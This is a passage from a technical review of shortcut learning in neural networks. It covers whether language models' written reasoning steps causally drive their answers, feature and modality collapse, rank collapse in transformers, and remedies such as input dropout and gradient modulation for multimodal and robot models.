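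Editing a written reasoning step shows whether a model follows the edited text, which may differ from how it used the step it wrote itself. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, compared text editing with activation patching, which copies internal activations from one run of a model into another. Their problems used invented words connected by facts in the prompt, so the model could not recall the answer from its training data. It had to follow two to six links and write down the word it reached at each one.

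For each step, the researchers created a version of the problem in which that step led to a different word and therefore to a different, known answer. They copied the activations for the new word into the original run at the place where the model had written the step. They counted a success only if the model gave the predicted new answer, because general disruption could also have changed the answer.

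| Intervention | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|
| Edit the written word | 88.2% | 67.6% |
| Patch the activations for the step | 76.9% | 54.8% |

Patching a random position in the larger model produced the predicted answer only 11.3% of the time, so most of the model's written steps influenced the answer. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane treat the text-editing result as an upper bound on that influence. Patching may also underestimate the influence, because the layers before the patch still process the original word.

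The smaller model's success rate under patching fell from 68% with two links to 30% with six, while the larger model's stayed between 75% and 79%. Jia and Mu found the opposite trend, with more influence on harder questions. The different measures could explain some of this disagreement. After a patch, the model must complete all the remaining links correctly to reach the predicted answer, and a weak model has more chances to fail in a six-link problem. Following an inserted error only requires reaching a wrong answer, which is easier on hard questions.

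*Bypassing the Rationale* (2026) compared the damage from patching the activations of a model's chain of thought with the damage from matched patches elsewhere. In some cases the chain had almost no influence, even though its text was plausible. Models tuned for reasoning tended to depend on their chains more than larger models without that tuning did.

### Reasoning in vectors

In latent reasoning, a model computes a series of vectors before it answers, instead of writing out steps. *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (2026) explains that in one common design, the training loss applies only to the visible answer, so nothing directly requires the vectors to represent reasoning steps. If the model can answer from the question alone, it may make as little use of the vectors as the text VAE made of its latent code.

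*Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) writes each vector as

$$H_t = f_t(H_{<t}, x, \epsilon_t; \theta),$$

where $H_{<t}$ stands for the earlier vectors, $x$ for the question, $\epsilon_t$ for noise and $\theta$ for the weights. Every step can draw on the question directly, as in the looped networks with injection. A late vector that affects the answer therefore need not contain anything computed by the earlier ones.

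Several models that reason about images hardly use the content of their latent vectors. *Imagination Helps Visual Reasoning, But Not Yet in Latent Space* (2026) replaced every latent vector in the model Monet with the same fixed vector, and Monet's answers barely changed. Another model, Mirage, was almost unaffected when Gaussian noise replaced its vectors. One version of Mirage failed when the researchers set the vectors close to zero, but it began repeating itself, so the unusual input may have caused the failure.

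*What's Holding Back Latent Visual Reasoning?* (2026) tested four such models, including Monet. For each model, at least one uninformative replacement left accuracy roughly unchanged, which is enough to show that the model did not need the original content to reach its score.

A model may need vectors in those positions without depending on their content. *CALR* (2026) tests for the two kinds of dependence separately. It swaps in vectors from other problems, which changes the content, and it deletes or randomises the vectors, which also disrupts their usual form. One system with continuous vectors was sensitive to the disrupted form (0.42 on the study's scale) but not to the changed content. It may have been using the extra positions for computation, or it may have failed because inputs without these vectors were unfamiliar.

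A second system in the same study used discrete codes but relied on the question instead of them. Removing the question from the answering stage while leaving the codes intact reduced its accuracy to 0.01. Input without the question was also unfamiliar to the system, so this result alone does not prove that the codes were useless. The study also found that little gradient reached the codes, which is consistent with gradient starvation.

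On arithmetic, *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) found that removing the latent vectors greatly reduced most models' accuracy, though one variant improved. The paper also used causal tracing, which disrupts a run and then restores one position at a time to see whether the original output returns. Restoring a latent vector never brought the output back, while restoring positions in the question was very effective in two of the models. This suggests that no single vector held the answer, even where the models needed the vectors as a group.

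### Telling a bypass from redundancy

If a model gives the same answer after a step in its written reasoning is corrupted, it has not necessarily ignored that reasoning. It may have recovered the answer from other steps, or the question may have been easy enough to answer directly. In either case the step is redundant, but training need not have taught the model to avoid the chain.

Steps in a reasoning chain often seem redundant. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) replaced single steps with text from other problems. When the researchers replaced steps they had singled out, accuracy fell by 0.2 percentage points, which is consistent with no effect. They interpret this as evidence that the model ignores those steps. But accuracy fell by only about 2 points when they replaced a randomly chosen step, so most answers did not depend on any one step. *Reasoning Models Know What's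 Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) also found little effect from changing single steps, including important ones, and attributes this to models recovering the answer from the rest of the chain.

Changing several steps together can reveal this kind of redundancy, just as removing two inputs together from the malware detector did more harm than the separate removals suggested. *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) measures each step's effect twice, once with the earlier steps intact and once with all of them altered. If a step matters only when the earlier steps are altered, the model can use it but has another source for the same information.

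Researchers can test whether the question alone is enough by asking the model to answer without a chain. As with the language model that received only hypotheses, success does not show which route the model uses when it has both the question and a chain. In a more controlled test, *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) keeps the chain but shuffles all its words and symbols. It also records whether the correct answer still appears among them, since a model could copy the answer without following any reasoning.

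To show that training created a bypass, researchers have to compare the same model before and after training. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) made this comparison for reinforcement learning that rewards correct final answers. The chain of thought's influence on the answer sometimes fell during training, mainly on tasks where accuracy improved less. On tasks where this influence and a measure of the chain's verifiability both ended low, models trained to answer without a chain came within about 5 percentage points, on average, of the accuracy of models trained with one. The models trained with a chain had apparently learned those tasks without learning to reason through them in writing.

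A model may come to rely less on its written chain of reasoning during training for two reasons. It may have become good enough to answer in one pass, which makes the chain redundant, or it may have stopped using a chain that would still help. Testing it on harder versions of the same task could separate these explanations. If the model cannot answer them directly, but can with an intact chain and fails when the chain is corrupted, it still uses its reasoning when it needs to. If a correct chain supplied by the experimenter makes no difference on problems the model gets wrong, the model is still bypassing the chain where it could have helped.

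Once a model can answer correctly without relying on its written reasoning, rewarding only the final answer does little to make it rely on that reasoning again. In one experiment in *Ceiling of a Task*, small models had perfect accuracy before reinforcement learning began. Every attempt earned the same reward, so the gradient vanished and the training left the models unchanged.

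## What happens to the bypassed features

A network that bypasses its backbone may still have useful features there, which affects how hard it is to repair. If the driving network's backbone already distinguishes red lights from green, a new output layer may be enough to make the car respond to them correctly. If the backbone never learned the difference, it needs further training on images. Researchers have used "collapse" for both conditions and for several others, including posterior collapse, in which an encoder stops storing information in its code.

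### Four outcomes and how to measure them

| Outcome | Measure | Sign in the driving network |
|---|---|---|
| Never learned | Probe accuracy | At every stage of training, a probe tells red lights from green no better than it would with an untrained backbone |
| Learned and then lost | Probe accuracy over the course of training | A probe succeeds halfway through training but fails at the end |
| Present but unused | Retraining the last layer | The car ignores the light until a new output layer replaces the old one |
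| Reduced to few dimensions | Effective rank | The features of very different scenes vary along only one or two directions |

Probing a network only at the end of training cannot show whether a missing feature never formed or formed and then disappeared, so a tester also needs checkpoints from earlier in training. Last-layer retraining, like a linear probe, freezes the backbone and fits a new linear layer to its features. But it trains that layer on the network's own task, using data that include enough cases where the shortcut cue fails.

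Effective rank estimates how many directions the features vary along. The tester collects the features of many inputs in a table, subtracts the average, and calculates the table's singular values $\sigma_1, \sigma_2, \ldots$, which measure the spread along perpendicular directions. With $p_i = \sigma_i / \sum_j \sigma_j$, the effective rank is

$$\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \log p_i\Big).$$

Three directions with equal spread give an effective rank of 3, and spreads of 10, 1 and 1 give about 1.8. A related measure, the stable rank $\sum_i \sigma_i^2/\sigma_1^2$, gives weak directions less weight, so it is only 1.02 for the unequal spreads. Neither number measures whether the directions contain anything useful.

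### Neural collapse is a different thing

Low rank can be a sign of successful training. When a classifier keeps training on balanced data long after it has stopped making errors on them, its last-layer features often undergo neural collapse, in which the features of all examples in a class converge on one point. The $K$ class points lie at equal distances from their common centre, and the angle between any two, measured from that centre, has a cosine of $-1/(K-1)$. This angle is 120 degrees for three classes and about 96 degrees for ten. The weights of the output layer line up with these points, and the network in effect assigns each input to the nearest one.

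The points for ten classes span nine dimensions, so the effective rank falls to 9 even if the last layer has hundreds of features. The features no longer vary within a class, but they separate the classes as widely as possible. This is the opposite of feature collapse, in which the representation no longer varies usefully with the input.

A shortcut can stop the pattern from forming. In *Navigate Beyond Shortcuts*, Wang, Sun and colleagues trained a network for 500 passes through a set of photographs in ten categories. The type of image corruption served as a cue, matching the category in all but 5% of the photographs. During the first 60 passes, the network quickly learned the photographs that fitted the cue, and its features moved towards the regular pattern but then stalled. The network eventually fitted the exceptions in the training data too, but its accuracy on new exceptions stayed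 low, and the features within each class never came together. On the same photographs without the cue, the pattern formed as expected.

The researchers conclude that the early features, which were organised around the cue, were hard to reverse. Memorising the exceptions, as in the experiments of Shah and colleagues, would produce the same curves. The researchers also expect a cue without exceptions to produce the full pattern of neural collapse, so this pattern does not prove that a network learned the intended features.

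### The best input learned least

An experiment from July 2026 gives an example of features that a network apparently never learned. *Fusion-Free Multimodal Classification with Heterogeneous Deep Ensembles* built an artificial task from ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. Each example was a set of three different photographs from the same category. Three deep image networks, the encoders, each processed one photograph, and a single linear layer combined their features.

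Two of the inputs drew on only 1% of the collection each, or about 13 pictures per category, which the examples used over and over again. The remaining input drew on nearly all the rest. An encoder trained on this plentiful input alone reached 74.4% accuracy. Inside the joint network, the same kind of encoder reached 2.6%, less than either of the encoders for the scarce inputs, which scored 6.7% and 6.4%. The researchers repeated the experiment with other divisions of the pictures:

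| Share of pictures for each scarce input | Plentiful input's encoder, trained alone | Same encoder inside the joint network | Whole joint network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 74.4% | 2.6% | 14.3% |
| 3% | 74.1% | 15.1% | 39.6% |
| 10% | 73.0% | 42.4% | 72.3% |
| 33% (nearly equal shares) | 65.1% | 52.5% | 87.1% |

The paper infers that the joint network reached zero training loss before any encoder had learned features that would work on new pictures. This is plausible because a network that memorises 13 pictures per category can label every training example from that scarce input alone, although this memorisation fails on new data. In linear networks, the unimodal phase ends because some error remains for the second input to explain, but here no training error remained.

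One scarce input was enough to cause the failure. When the three inputs drew on 1%, 30% and 69% of the pictures, the encoders for the two larger inputs scored about 6% each in the joint network, although those inputs could have supported accuracies of 63.8% and 71.9% on their own.

In a smaller experiment with two inputs and 100 categories, a weak input did this damage when the network could learn it quickly but not when it was slow to learn, as gradient starvation predicts. When one input drew on 5% of the pictures, the joint network scored 34.0%, although the other input alone gave 76.3%. The researchers then gave each input half the pictures and added heavy noise to one, which made it less useful and slower to learn. The noisy input scored 7.0% by itself, but the joint network reached 70.2%, slightly better than the clean input alone.

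Moving fusion somewhat earlier did not help. The researchers added blocks that exchange information between the encoders. Accuracy was 34.0% without these blocks, 35.3% with one and 33.6% with two. But the earliest block came after three of the encoders' four stages, so the test doesn't show what fusion near the input would have done.

The scoring method also leaves some doubt about what the encoders had learned. The researchers passed each encoder's features through the joint network's own output weights instead of training a new probe. The 2.6% therefore means that the joint network could get almost nothing from its best input. A new probe might have found useful features that those weights ignored.

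### Features that seem lost may be unused

Tsoy and Konstantinov's layer-by-layer experiments, which mixed blocks trained on clean and altered images, also help distinguish features a network lacks from features it has but ignores. To measure what they call forgetting, they kept the early blocks from a network trained on altered images and trained the remaining blocks on clean images. If the early blocks still contained the useful features, the later blocks could learn to use them, and the error would be close to that of a network trained entirely on clean images.

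They measured encoding of the cue with the reverse combination, in which clean early blocks fed later blocks trained on altered images. The amount by which this lowered the error shows how much the early blocks had contributed to the shortcut. The table gives results for an 18-layer network on the photographs with a digit in the corner, and on a task where the network had to recognise hair colour and gender was the cue. Each number is the block's share of the total increase in error, in per cent:

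| Block | Digit cue: encoding | Digit cue: forgetting | Gender cue: encoding | Gender cue: forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (nearest the input) | 2.4 | 0.2 | 0.7 | −0.2 |
| 2 | 10.5 | 0.9 | −3.2 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 26.1 | 1.8 | 9.2 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 45.6 | 2.0 | 23.0 | 3.3 |
| 5 | 15.7 | 19.3 | 64.5 | 15.9 |
| 6 (output layer) | 0.1 | 76.1 | 6.2 | 80.2 |

The network encoded the cue before the layers where it lost the intended features, but not always in shallow layers. It encoded gender, which is harder to detect than a digit in a fixed corner, mainly in the last block before the output layer.

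"Forgetting" suggests that the network once had the features and lost them. The experiment can't show this because it compared networks trained on different data, not one network at different times. The output layer accounted for 67% to 88% of the forgetting across three datasets and four architectures, and that layer only weights features that earlier layers have already computed.

With the digit cue, the 18-layer network's error on clean images rose from 4.3% to 25.3%. The forgetting shares imply that training only the output layer on clean images would have given an error of about 9%. Most of the useful information was therefore present but unused, and the rest was missing. These networks started from weights pretrained on ImageNet, so they had general visual features before any cue was introduced. A backbone trained from random weights on data with an easy cue may have less to recover.

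### Retraining only the last layer

In 2022, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson used this idea to develop a remedy called deep feature reweighting, which leaves the backbone unchanged and adjusts only the output layer's weights. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025), in *An XAI-based Analysis of Shortcut Learning in Neural Networks*, explain that the method assumes the backbone has learned enough about all the features, including those the original output layer barely used.

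Their own results with bird photographs support part of this assumption. They fine-tuned a pretrained 18-layer network on pictures in which every land bird stood in front of land and every waterbird in front of water. They then tested it with the backgrounds swapped. Rearranging their accuracies shows how often the network answered "land bird":

| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
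| Land bird | 99% | 34% |
| Waterbird | 78% | 6% |

Changing the background behind the same birds moved the answers by 65 to 72 percentage points. But with the same background, changing the type of bird still moved them by 21 to 28 points. Information about the bird was reaching the output even though nothing in the training data favored it over the background.

A medical dataset showed how little retraining can achieve when features mix the cue with the evidence. In pictures of skin lesions, a coloured calibration patch appeared in nearly half of the benign training images and in none of the malignant ones. For the test, Le and colleagues inserted patches into malignant images. The table shows the share of each group that an 18-layer network classified correctly:

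| | Benign, no patch | Malignant, no patch | Malignant, patch inserted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 92% | 57% | 37% |
| New output layer | 81% | 75% | 51% |
| Patch neurons removed, then new output layer | 81% | 77% | 56% |

Training new output layers on data with equal numbers from each group raised the network's accuracy on malignant images in general but lowered it on benign ones. Inserting a patch lowered accuracy by 20 points before retraining and by 24 points after, so the network had not become less sensitive to the patch.

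To see why, Le and colleagues made a heat map for each neuron in the last layer, showing which part of the image it responded to, and measured how much of the highlighted area fell on the patch. Some neurons responded almost entirely to the patch and others almost entirely to the lesion. A third, mixed group responded to one or the other depending on the image. A new output layer can ignore a neuron that detects only patches, but lowering the weight of a mixed neuron also removes information about the lesion. Removing the patch neurons before retraining helped slightly but left the mixed ones in place. In transformers, neurons that responded only to the cue were harder to find.

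Successful retraining is good evidence that a network had useful features it wasn't using. Failed retraining is weaker evidence that it lacked them, because the features may exist in a form that a linear layer can't separate from the cue.

### Noise in shared neurons

Networks with several inputs often rely on only some of them, a result known as modality collapse. The term describes only which inputs affect the output, so the features of an ignored input may be missing from the network or present but unused. *A Closer Look at Multimodal Representation Collapse* (Chaudhuri, Dutta et al., 2025) attributes the collapse to neurons in the fusion module that respond to features from more than one input.

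Suppose one such neuron in the driving network responds both to the car's speed and to glare in the camera image. Lowering the neuron's weight would suppress the glare but also lose information about speed. If the network keeps the weight, the glare continues to disturb the output and can cancel the benefit of the camera's useful features, such as the colour of the traffic light. Using the camera then barely reduces the loss, and the network comes to depend on speed.

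Chaudhuri and colleagues argue that training encourages this sharing because gradient descent tends to change the weights along only a few directions, so several features have to use the same neurons. Their theorem assumes that every feature contributes the same amount of unique information about the answer, which is unlikely for inputs as different as a speed reading and a camera image.

They also give a lower bound on the probability that a neuron combines features from different inputs:

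$$p \geq m(m-1)\,\frac{d_{\min}^2}{\left(\sum_i d_i\right)^2},$$

where $m$ is the number of inputs, $d_i$ the number of features from input $i$ and $d_{\min}$ the smallest of these numbers. The paper describes this as quadratic growth in the number of inputs. But if every input supplies the same number of features, the bound is just $1 - 1/m$, or 50% for two inputs and 75% for four, and its growth slows down as inputs are added. For a camera with 512 features and a speed module with 8, it is about 0.05%. The bound therefore guarantees almost nothing about small side inputs.

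The theorem on interference also has a problem. It is about pairs of features that cancel each other, where at least one should help predict the answer. But the formal definition requires the two features' mutual information with the answer to add up to zero. Since mutual information is never negative, this is possible only if neither feature helps predict the answer. The verbal argument may still be right, but the theorem as written does not prove it.

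The experimental evidence comes mainly from models that used hospital records to predict whether patients would die or return to hospital. When Chaudhuri and colleagues trained the encoder for the neglected input only through the joint network, its features predicted the outcome less well than when the encoder also had its own loss. The gap grew as they added inputs. Gradient starvation would produce the same result, because an encoder with its own loss keeps receiving a training signal after the other inputs have reduced the joint error.

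A second experiment tested the researchers' explanation more specifically. They gave the neglected input increasing weight to force the network to use it. Once the weight reached about four times its normal value, the rank of the combined features dropped sharply, falling below the rank that the neglected input's encoder reached by itself. This suggests that the fusion module had too few directions for the extra features. The rank fell much less when the researchers first trained the neglected encoder to produce features similar to those of the dominant one.

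Replacing the neglected encoder in this way also improved three existing fusion methods. In the best of them, the chance that the model ranked a patient who died above one who survived rose from 92.0% to 93.5%. These experiments measure rank, loss and accuracy, but they do not identify the shared neurons or test whether separating them restores the neglected input.

Modality collapse can occur without shared neurons. In the three-photograph experiment, each encoder had its own weights in a single linear output layer, with no neurons between fusion and the output where features could mix. The network still gained almost nothing from its best input. Noise in shared neurons may worsen the collapse in networks with larger fusion modules, but even without that noise, an input the network learns quickly can keep it from learning much from a slower one.

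### Does early neglect do lasting damage?

In the small linear example with late injection, the damage is easy to undo, even when speed and traffic light are perfectly correlated. If an engineer removed the speed input after the backbone's weights had stopped at 0.11 and continued training, the weights would reach 0.5 after about 7 time units, compared with about 8 from scratch. The bypassed backbone is just untrained, and it learns normally once there is an error to correct.

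Non-linear networks can recover less well. Kleinman, Achille and Soatto tested this in *Critical Learning Periods for Multisensory Integration in Deep Networks* by temporarily weakening one of two equally useful inputs. The term "critical period" comes from biology, where it means a stage of development in which poor sensory experience has permanent effects. For example, a child with an uncorrected vision problem in one eye may never recover full use of that eye.

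Kleinman and colleagues cut small photographs in half and sent the left and right halves through separate early layers, whose outputs the network then added. For the first part of training they blurred the right half. They then restored it and trained for another 180 passes, enough for the network to converge. To find out which half each unit in the last layer responded to, they held one half fixed, varied the other and measured the variance of the unit's output. If $V_L$ is the variance due to the left half and $V_R$ the variance due to the right, the unit's score is

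$$\frac{V_L - V_R}{V_L + V_R}.$$

A score of 1 means that the unit responds only to the left half, −1 only to the right, and 0 equally to both.

After normal training, most units responded about equally to both halves. When the right half had been blurred for long enough, they responded only to the left half, even though the right half had been sharp for the last 180 passes. The network's accuracy also stayed below normal, and the drop grew with the length of the blurred period and the depth of the network. But accuracy fell much less than one would expect from the unit scores, because the left half was often enough to recognise the object.

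Mismatched halves can also cause this. In another experiment, both halves stayed sharp but came from different photographs for a time, and the network had to name the object in one or the other. After training returned to matching halves, individual units tended to respond to the left or the right but not to both. The network could use each half separately but was worse at combining them.

Combining inputs matters more for some tasks than others. Kleinman and colleagues trained a transformer to identify the action in a video from two frames. One frame is often not enough, because the action depends on movement between frames. When they paired frames from different videos during an early part of training, final accuracy fell by up to 20%.

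These effects required depth, even in linear networks. With a single layer and uncorrelated inputs, removing one input did not affect how the network learned the others, but with a hidden layer it could delay the learning of another feature. The deep linear network eventually replaced its early solution with the best one, which the non-linear networks failed to do. This recovery seems to conflict with the linear experiments on two parallel paths, where early impairment had lasting effects on how much each path learned. In those networks, however, any division between the paths gave the same output, so no error remained to correct the imbalance.

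These results suggest that removing a shortcut late in training may not be enough to make a network use the input it neglected. They don't show this directly, because Kleinman and colleagues chose inputs that were equally informative and equally easy to learn, while a speed reading and a camera image differ in both respects. The blur also degraded the input, whereas a camera in a bypassed network supplies clear images throughout.

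### When the gradient cannot get back in

A neglected backbone can recover only if a training signal reaches the weights that have to change. In *Force without transmission*, Hofmann and Mäder (October 2026) studied a severe case in transformers where the signal did not reach those weights. They induced rank collapse in small language models with 12 or 24 blocks by weakening the skip connections. In rank collapse, the representations of all the tokens in a text point in nearly the same direction, so the network can no longer tell the tokens apart.

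In one experiment, each model trained normally for 1,500 steps before the skip weight $\alpha$ was gradually reduced from 1 to 0.02. The stable rank in the last block fell from nearly 8 to below 1.5, and the models' predictions became about as poor as those of a model that predicts from token frequencies alone. Because the models had been learning normally before the change, this is a clear case of networks losing features they had learned.

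The sample was small. In the main study, the collapse settled in eight models, three with 12 blocks and five with 24. Two other 12-block models recovered before it settled. A replication added five models of each depth. All the models had 9 to 11 million weights and trained on the same stream of text.

None of the 18 collapsed models recovered in another 4,000 steps with the skips still weak. Adding loss terms that penalised low rank did not help either. One of these terms produced a substantial gradient, but it did not reach the weights that determine which tokens each token attends to. If all tokens look alike, attending to a different one does not change the output, so the gradient for those weights is close to zero. This differs from gradient starvation because the error was large.

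Restoring the skip connections reopened the path. When Hofmann and Mäder gradually raised $\alpha$ back to 1, the rank recovered in all 18 models. A partial restoration was less reliable, especially after a delay. The table shows how many models recovered when the researchers set $\alpha$ to 0.3 at different times after the collapse had settled:

| Further steps before restoration | 12 blocks, main study | 12 blocks, replication | 24 blocks, main study | 24 blocks, replication |
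|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 of 3 | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| 500 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| 1,500 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| 3,000 | 1 of 3 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

The deeper models did not recover in any of the 30 attempts. These attempts came from only ten models, each tested at three delays, so they are not 30 independent results. Hofmann and Mäder predicted the failures in the replication before running it, which makes a chance finding less likely. They did not find out what changes in a model while it remains collapsed.

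The failures also all came from restoring the skips to 0.3, and the researchers did not try a delayed return to full strength. When they raised $\alpha$ gradually, the 24-block models recovered only once $\alpha$ reached 1, after well over 500 further steps with weakened skips. The deeper models may therefore have needed a more complete restoration rather than an earlier one.

Restoring the skips brought the rank back in 42 runs, but all 42 ended with a higher loss than a healthy model at the same step. The median gap was 0.44 nats, or about 55% higher perplexity. Some of that gap may come from the training time lost during the collapse.

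Hofmann and Mäder could not produce a lasting rank collapse by ordinary means while the skip connections were intact. None of the 24 runs with very strong weight decay or unusually large starting weights collapsed. Multiplying the learning rate by 16 for 200 steps pushed the rank below the threshold in eight new models, but the gradient still reached the attention weights and all eight recovered their rank without treatment. With a multiplier of 32, none recovered within 4,000 steps, although the rank was still rising at the end. A driving network with ordinary skip connections is therefore unlikely to suffer a lasting collapse merely because it relies on speed. The greater risk is weakening the skips too far to make the network use its backbone.

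## Remedies that change the route

Engineers can make a network use its backbone without weakening its skip connections. They can restrict a side input if the easy route starts there, change what the easy route carries, or give the backbone its own training signal. Most of these remedies leave the backbone more error to reduce. One instead leaves the trained module less error to reduce, so that the module doesn't learn something unwanted.

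### Blanking the side input during training

Input dropout sets the side input to zero on a random share of training examples. The side route can't help on those examples, so they keep training the backbone even if the side input predicts the answer well.

In the small linear example with late injection, the output is $f = ws + a^3x$, where $s$ is the side information and $x$ is the signal the backbone should extract. If training blanks $s$ with probability $p$, the equations become

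$$\frac{da}{dt} = a^2\,\big(1 - a^3 - (1-p)\rho w\big), \qquad \frac{dw}{dt} = (1-p)\big(\rho\,(1 - a^3) - w\big),$$

where $\rho$ is again the correlation between the two signals. Once $w$ has settled, the backbone's training signal is $1-(1-p)\rho^2$ of its initial value. With a correlation of 0.9, that is 19% without dropout and about 60% if training blanks the side input half the time.

The backbone now always takes over eventually, even with a perfect correlation. Its weights reach 0.5 after about 29 time units if $p$ is 25% and about 14 if $p$ is 50%, compared with 8 when there is no side information.

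Dropout has also worked well in a large robot model. Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *SLA*, continued training π0.5 on a wide range of robot data and varied how often the model went without the arm's state:

| Dropout rate for the state | Average success |
|---|---|
| 0% | 38.1% |
| 25% | 79.2% |
| 50% | 53.9% |
| 75% | 61.9% |
| 100% | 56.7% |

Every dropout rate beat ordinary training, and even removing the state completely raised success by almost 19 points. The best rate is less certain, because success fell by 25 points between rates of 25% and 50% and then rose again, which suggests a good deal of chance variation. The highest success figure equals the model's average on RoboTwin 2.0, a simulated benchmark that trains models on tidy demonstrations and then changes the scene in half the tests. If the comparison used that benchmark, it tested the model under the kind of change that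 exposes a shortcut.

A 2026 notebook from another robot project, *The state shortcut*, records a failure. The project blanked the arm's state on 80% of training examples and measured how far the predicted actions were from those in recorded demonstrations. The table gives the mean absolute error for the first action:

| | State available | State masked |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.94 | 24.08 |
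| Training with 80% dropout | 8.56 | 8.11 |

Dropout removed the model's dependence on the state, but the model didn't learn to predict actions equally well from its cameras. With the state available, its error over the whole predicted action sequence rose by 2.64.

This result has not been peer-reviewed and may overstate the increase in error. The test was open-loop, so using the shortcut improved scores, and some of the increase could come from losing that advantage. The project's model also predicted absolute joint positions, a format that prevented Zhao and colleagues' state-free models from working at new table heights.

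The notebook also summarises a real-robot test from a 2026 paper on a system called ReViP. With the arm's state masked, the robot carried on as if it had finished an unfinished task in 17 of 50 trials, down from 46, but overall success fell from 70% to 40%. Masking also removes state information that the robot has legitimate uses for.

Adding noise to the state is a gentler option. According to the notebook, the 2025 paper Adapt Your Body matched the amount of noise to the difference between the states in the demonstrations and those the robot reached by itself. On one simulated task, this gave 56.7% success, compared with 44.8% for 80% dropout. Its authors later withdrew the paper without giving a reason.

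### Slowing the dominant route

Engineers can also leave the input intact and slow the learning of the weights that process it. Peng, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Balanced Multimodal Learning via On-the-fly Gradient Modulation*, introduced a method that does this automatically for networks with two inputs, such as images and sound. At each step it estimates how much probability each input's pathway would give the correct answers by itself. Let $r$ be one input's total divided by the other's. The method multiplies the gradient for that input's encoder by

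$$k = \begin{cases} 1-\tanh(\alpha r) & \text{if } r > 1,\\ 1 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the effect. With $\alpha = 0.5$, an encoder that is twice as far ahead keeps 24% of its gradient. The rule is abrupt, since an encoder that is only just ahead already drops to 54%.

Modulation helps the weaker encoder without directly increasing its gradient. It keeps the error high for longer, so the weaker encoder gets more training before the error signal fades. Peng and colleagues tested this on videos labelled by their sounds. They froze each encoder from a jointly trained network and fitted a new classifier to its features. Both encoders did worse than ones trained alone, and the image encoder, the weaker of the two on this dataset, lost more. Modulation improved both encoders, and the image encoder gained more.

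The follow-up paper *On-the-fly Modulation for Balanced Multimodal Learning* (2024) acknowledges that slowing one encoder also slows training as a whole. It may also hurt generalisation. Gradient descent usually estimates each step from a small random batch of examples, and the resulting noise seems to help networks generalise. Shrinking the gradient shrinks this noise, so Peng and colleagues add noise back.

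Moderately slowing the side route may achieve very little. In the linear example with perfect correlation, slowing it to 30% of its normal speed raises the backbone's final share of the output only from 0.1% to 0.3%. Slowing it to 10% gives 18%, and slowing it to 1% gives 91%. The backbone can get ahead only if the side route learns more slowly than the backbone would by itself. Gradient scaling changes only the order of learning, and a complete bypass still has zero loss. Dropout raises the loss of a complete bypass, because the bypass fails whenever the side input is blank.

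### Holding back a robot's sense of its own position

A more recent method slows the side route mainly at the moments when it does harm. Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026) found those moments with a substitution test in *When would Vision-Proprioception Policies Fail in Robotic Manipulation?* A camera-only model controlled a robot arm, and for ten steps the researchers replaced its actions with those of a model that also received the arm's state. The substitution had little effect while the arm was moving steadily, but it noticeably reduced success when the arm had to find its next target.

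Their method, Gradient Adjustment with Phase-guidance (GAP), first splits each demonstration into stretches of steady motion, using changes in the hand's position, its angle and the gripper. A small recurrent network then estimates the probability $q$ that a given moment is a transition between two such stretches. During the first half of training, the weights $\omega_s$ of the state module follow

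$$\omega_s \leftarrow \omega_s - \lambda\,(1-q)\,\eta\,\nabla L(\omega_s),$$

with $\lambda = 0.3$, so they learn least when a transition is likely. The camera module learns at its normal speed throughout.

The table gives success rates in per cent for simulated tasks. The averages cover all eight tasks in the main comparison:

| Model | Average | Assembling two parts | Pushing an object behind a wall |
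|---|---|---|---|
| Camera only | 72.6 | 82.6 | 63.2 |
| Camera and state | 62.8 | 74.6 | 54.4 |
| Camera and state, with state dropout | 73.3 | 89.2 | 79.2 |
| Camera and state, with GAP | 80.7 | 94.2 | 73.6 |

Adding the state in the ordinary way lowered average success by about 10 points. Dropout recovered that loss, and GAP raised success above the level reached without the state. GAP beat dropout on seven of the eight tasks. On the wall task, dropout led by almost 6 points, but GAP led when the researchers used a different output module.

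Lu and colleagues also tested the visual features by freezing the camera module and training a new output module on its features alone. On the assembly task, this gave 61% success without GAP and 74% with it. When they moved the objects to positions outside the training range, the figures were 45% and 69%. GAP therefore improved what the camera module learned, not just how much the network used it. The camera-only model still did better on both tests, at about 83% and 78%, though it had the advantage of training its output and camera modules together.

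GAP is sensitive to its settings. Success on the assembly task was 94% when GAP ran for 50 of the 100 passes through the data but 72% when it ran for 90, below the 75% without any adjustment. Setting $\lambda$ to 0.8 gave 70%. The paper is also inconsistent about what $\lambda$ does. In the formula, a smaller $\lambda$ slows the state module more, but the text attributes the poor results at 0.1 to the gradient not being reduced enough.

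It is also unclear how much the timing matters. The published algorithm averages $q$ over each batch of 128 moments before applying it. If these moments are a random sample, the average barely changes from batch to batch, and GAP slows the state module's learning by a nearly constant factor. Less accurate ways of finding the transitions gave worse results, but they would also have changed the average. Reproducing the method also requires applying the factor to the update step rather than the gradient, because Adam, the optimiser that Lu and colleagues used, largely cancels a constant rescaling of the gradient.

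### A route to delete after training

Dropout and gradient scaling suit a side input that the finished network still needs. When information should not influence the finished network at all, engineers can let an easy route absorb that information during training and then delete the route.

Goyal, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Shortcuts in Adapter Training via Providing the Shortcuts*, did this with image generators. An adapter is a small trainable module that steers a large frozen model. Theirs passes a person's appearance from a photograph to the generator, which can then draw that person in new scenes. Such adapters are usually trained to reproduce the photograph itself, which rewards them for copying everything in it, including pose, expression and lighting. A user who asks for a snarl may then get a smile because the person was smiling in the photograph.

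The remedy supplies the pose and expression through a second module while the adapter trains. If $X$ is the photograph, $C$ the unwanted information, $A$ the adapter, $S$ the second module and $G$ the generator, training minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[L\big(G(A(X),\,S(C)),\,X\big)\big].$$

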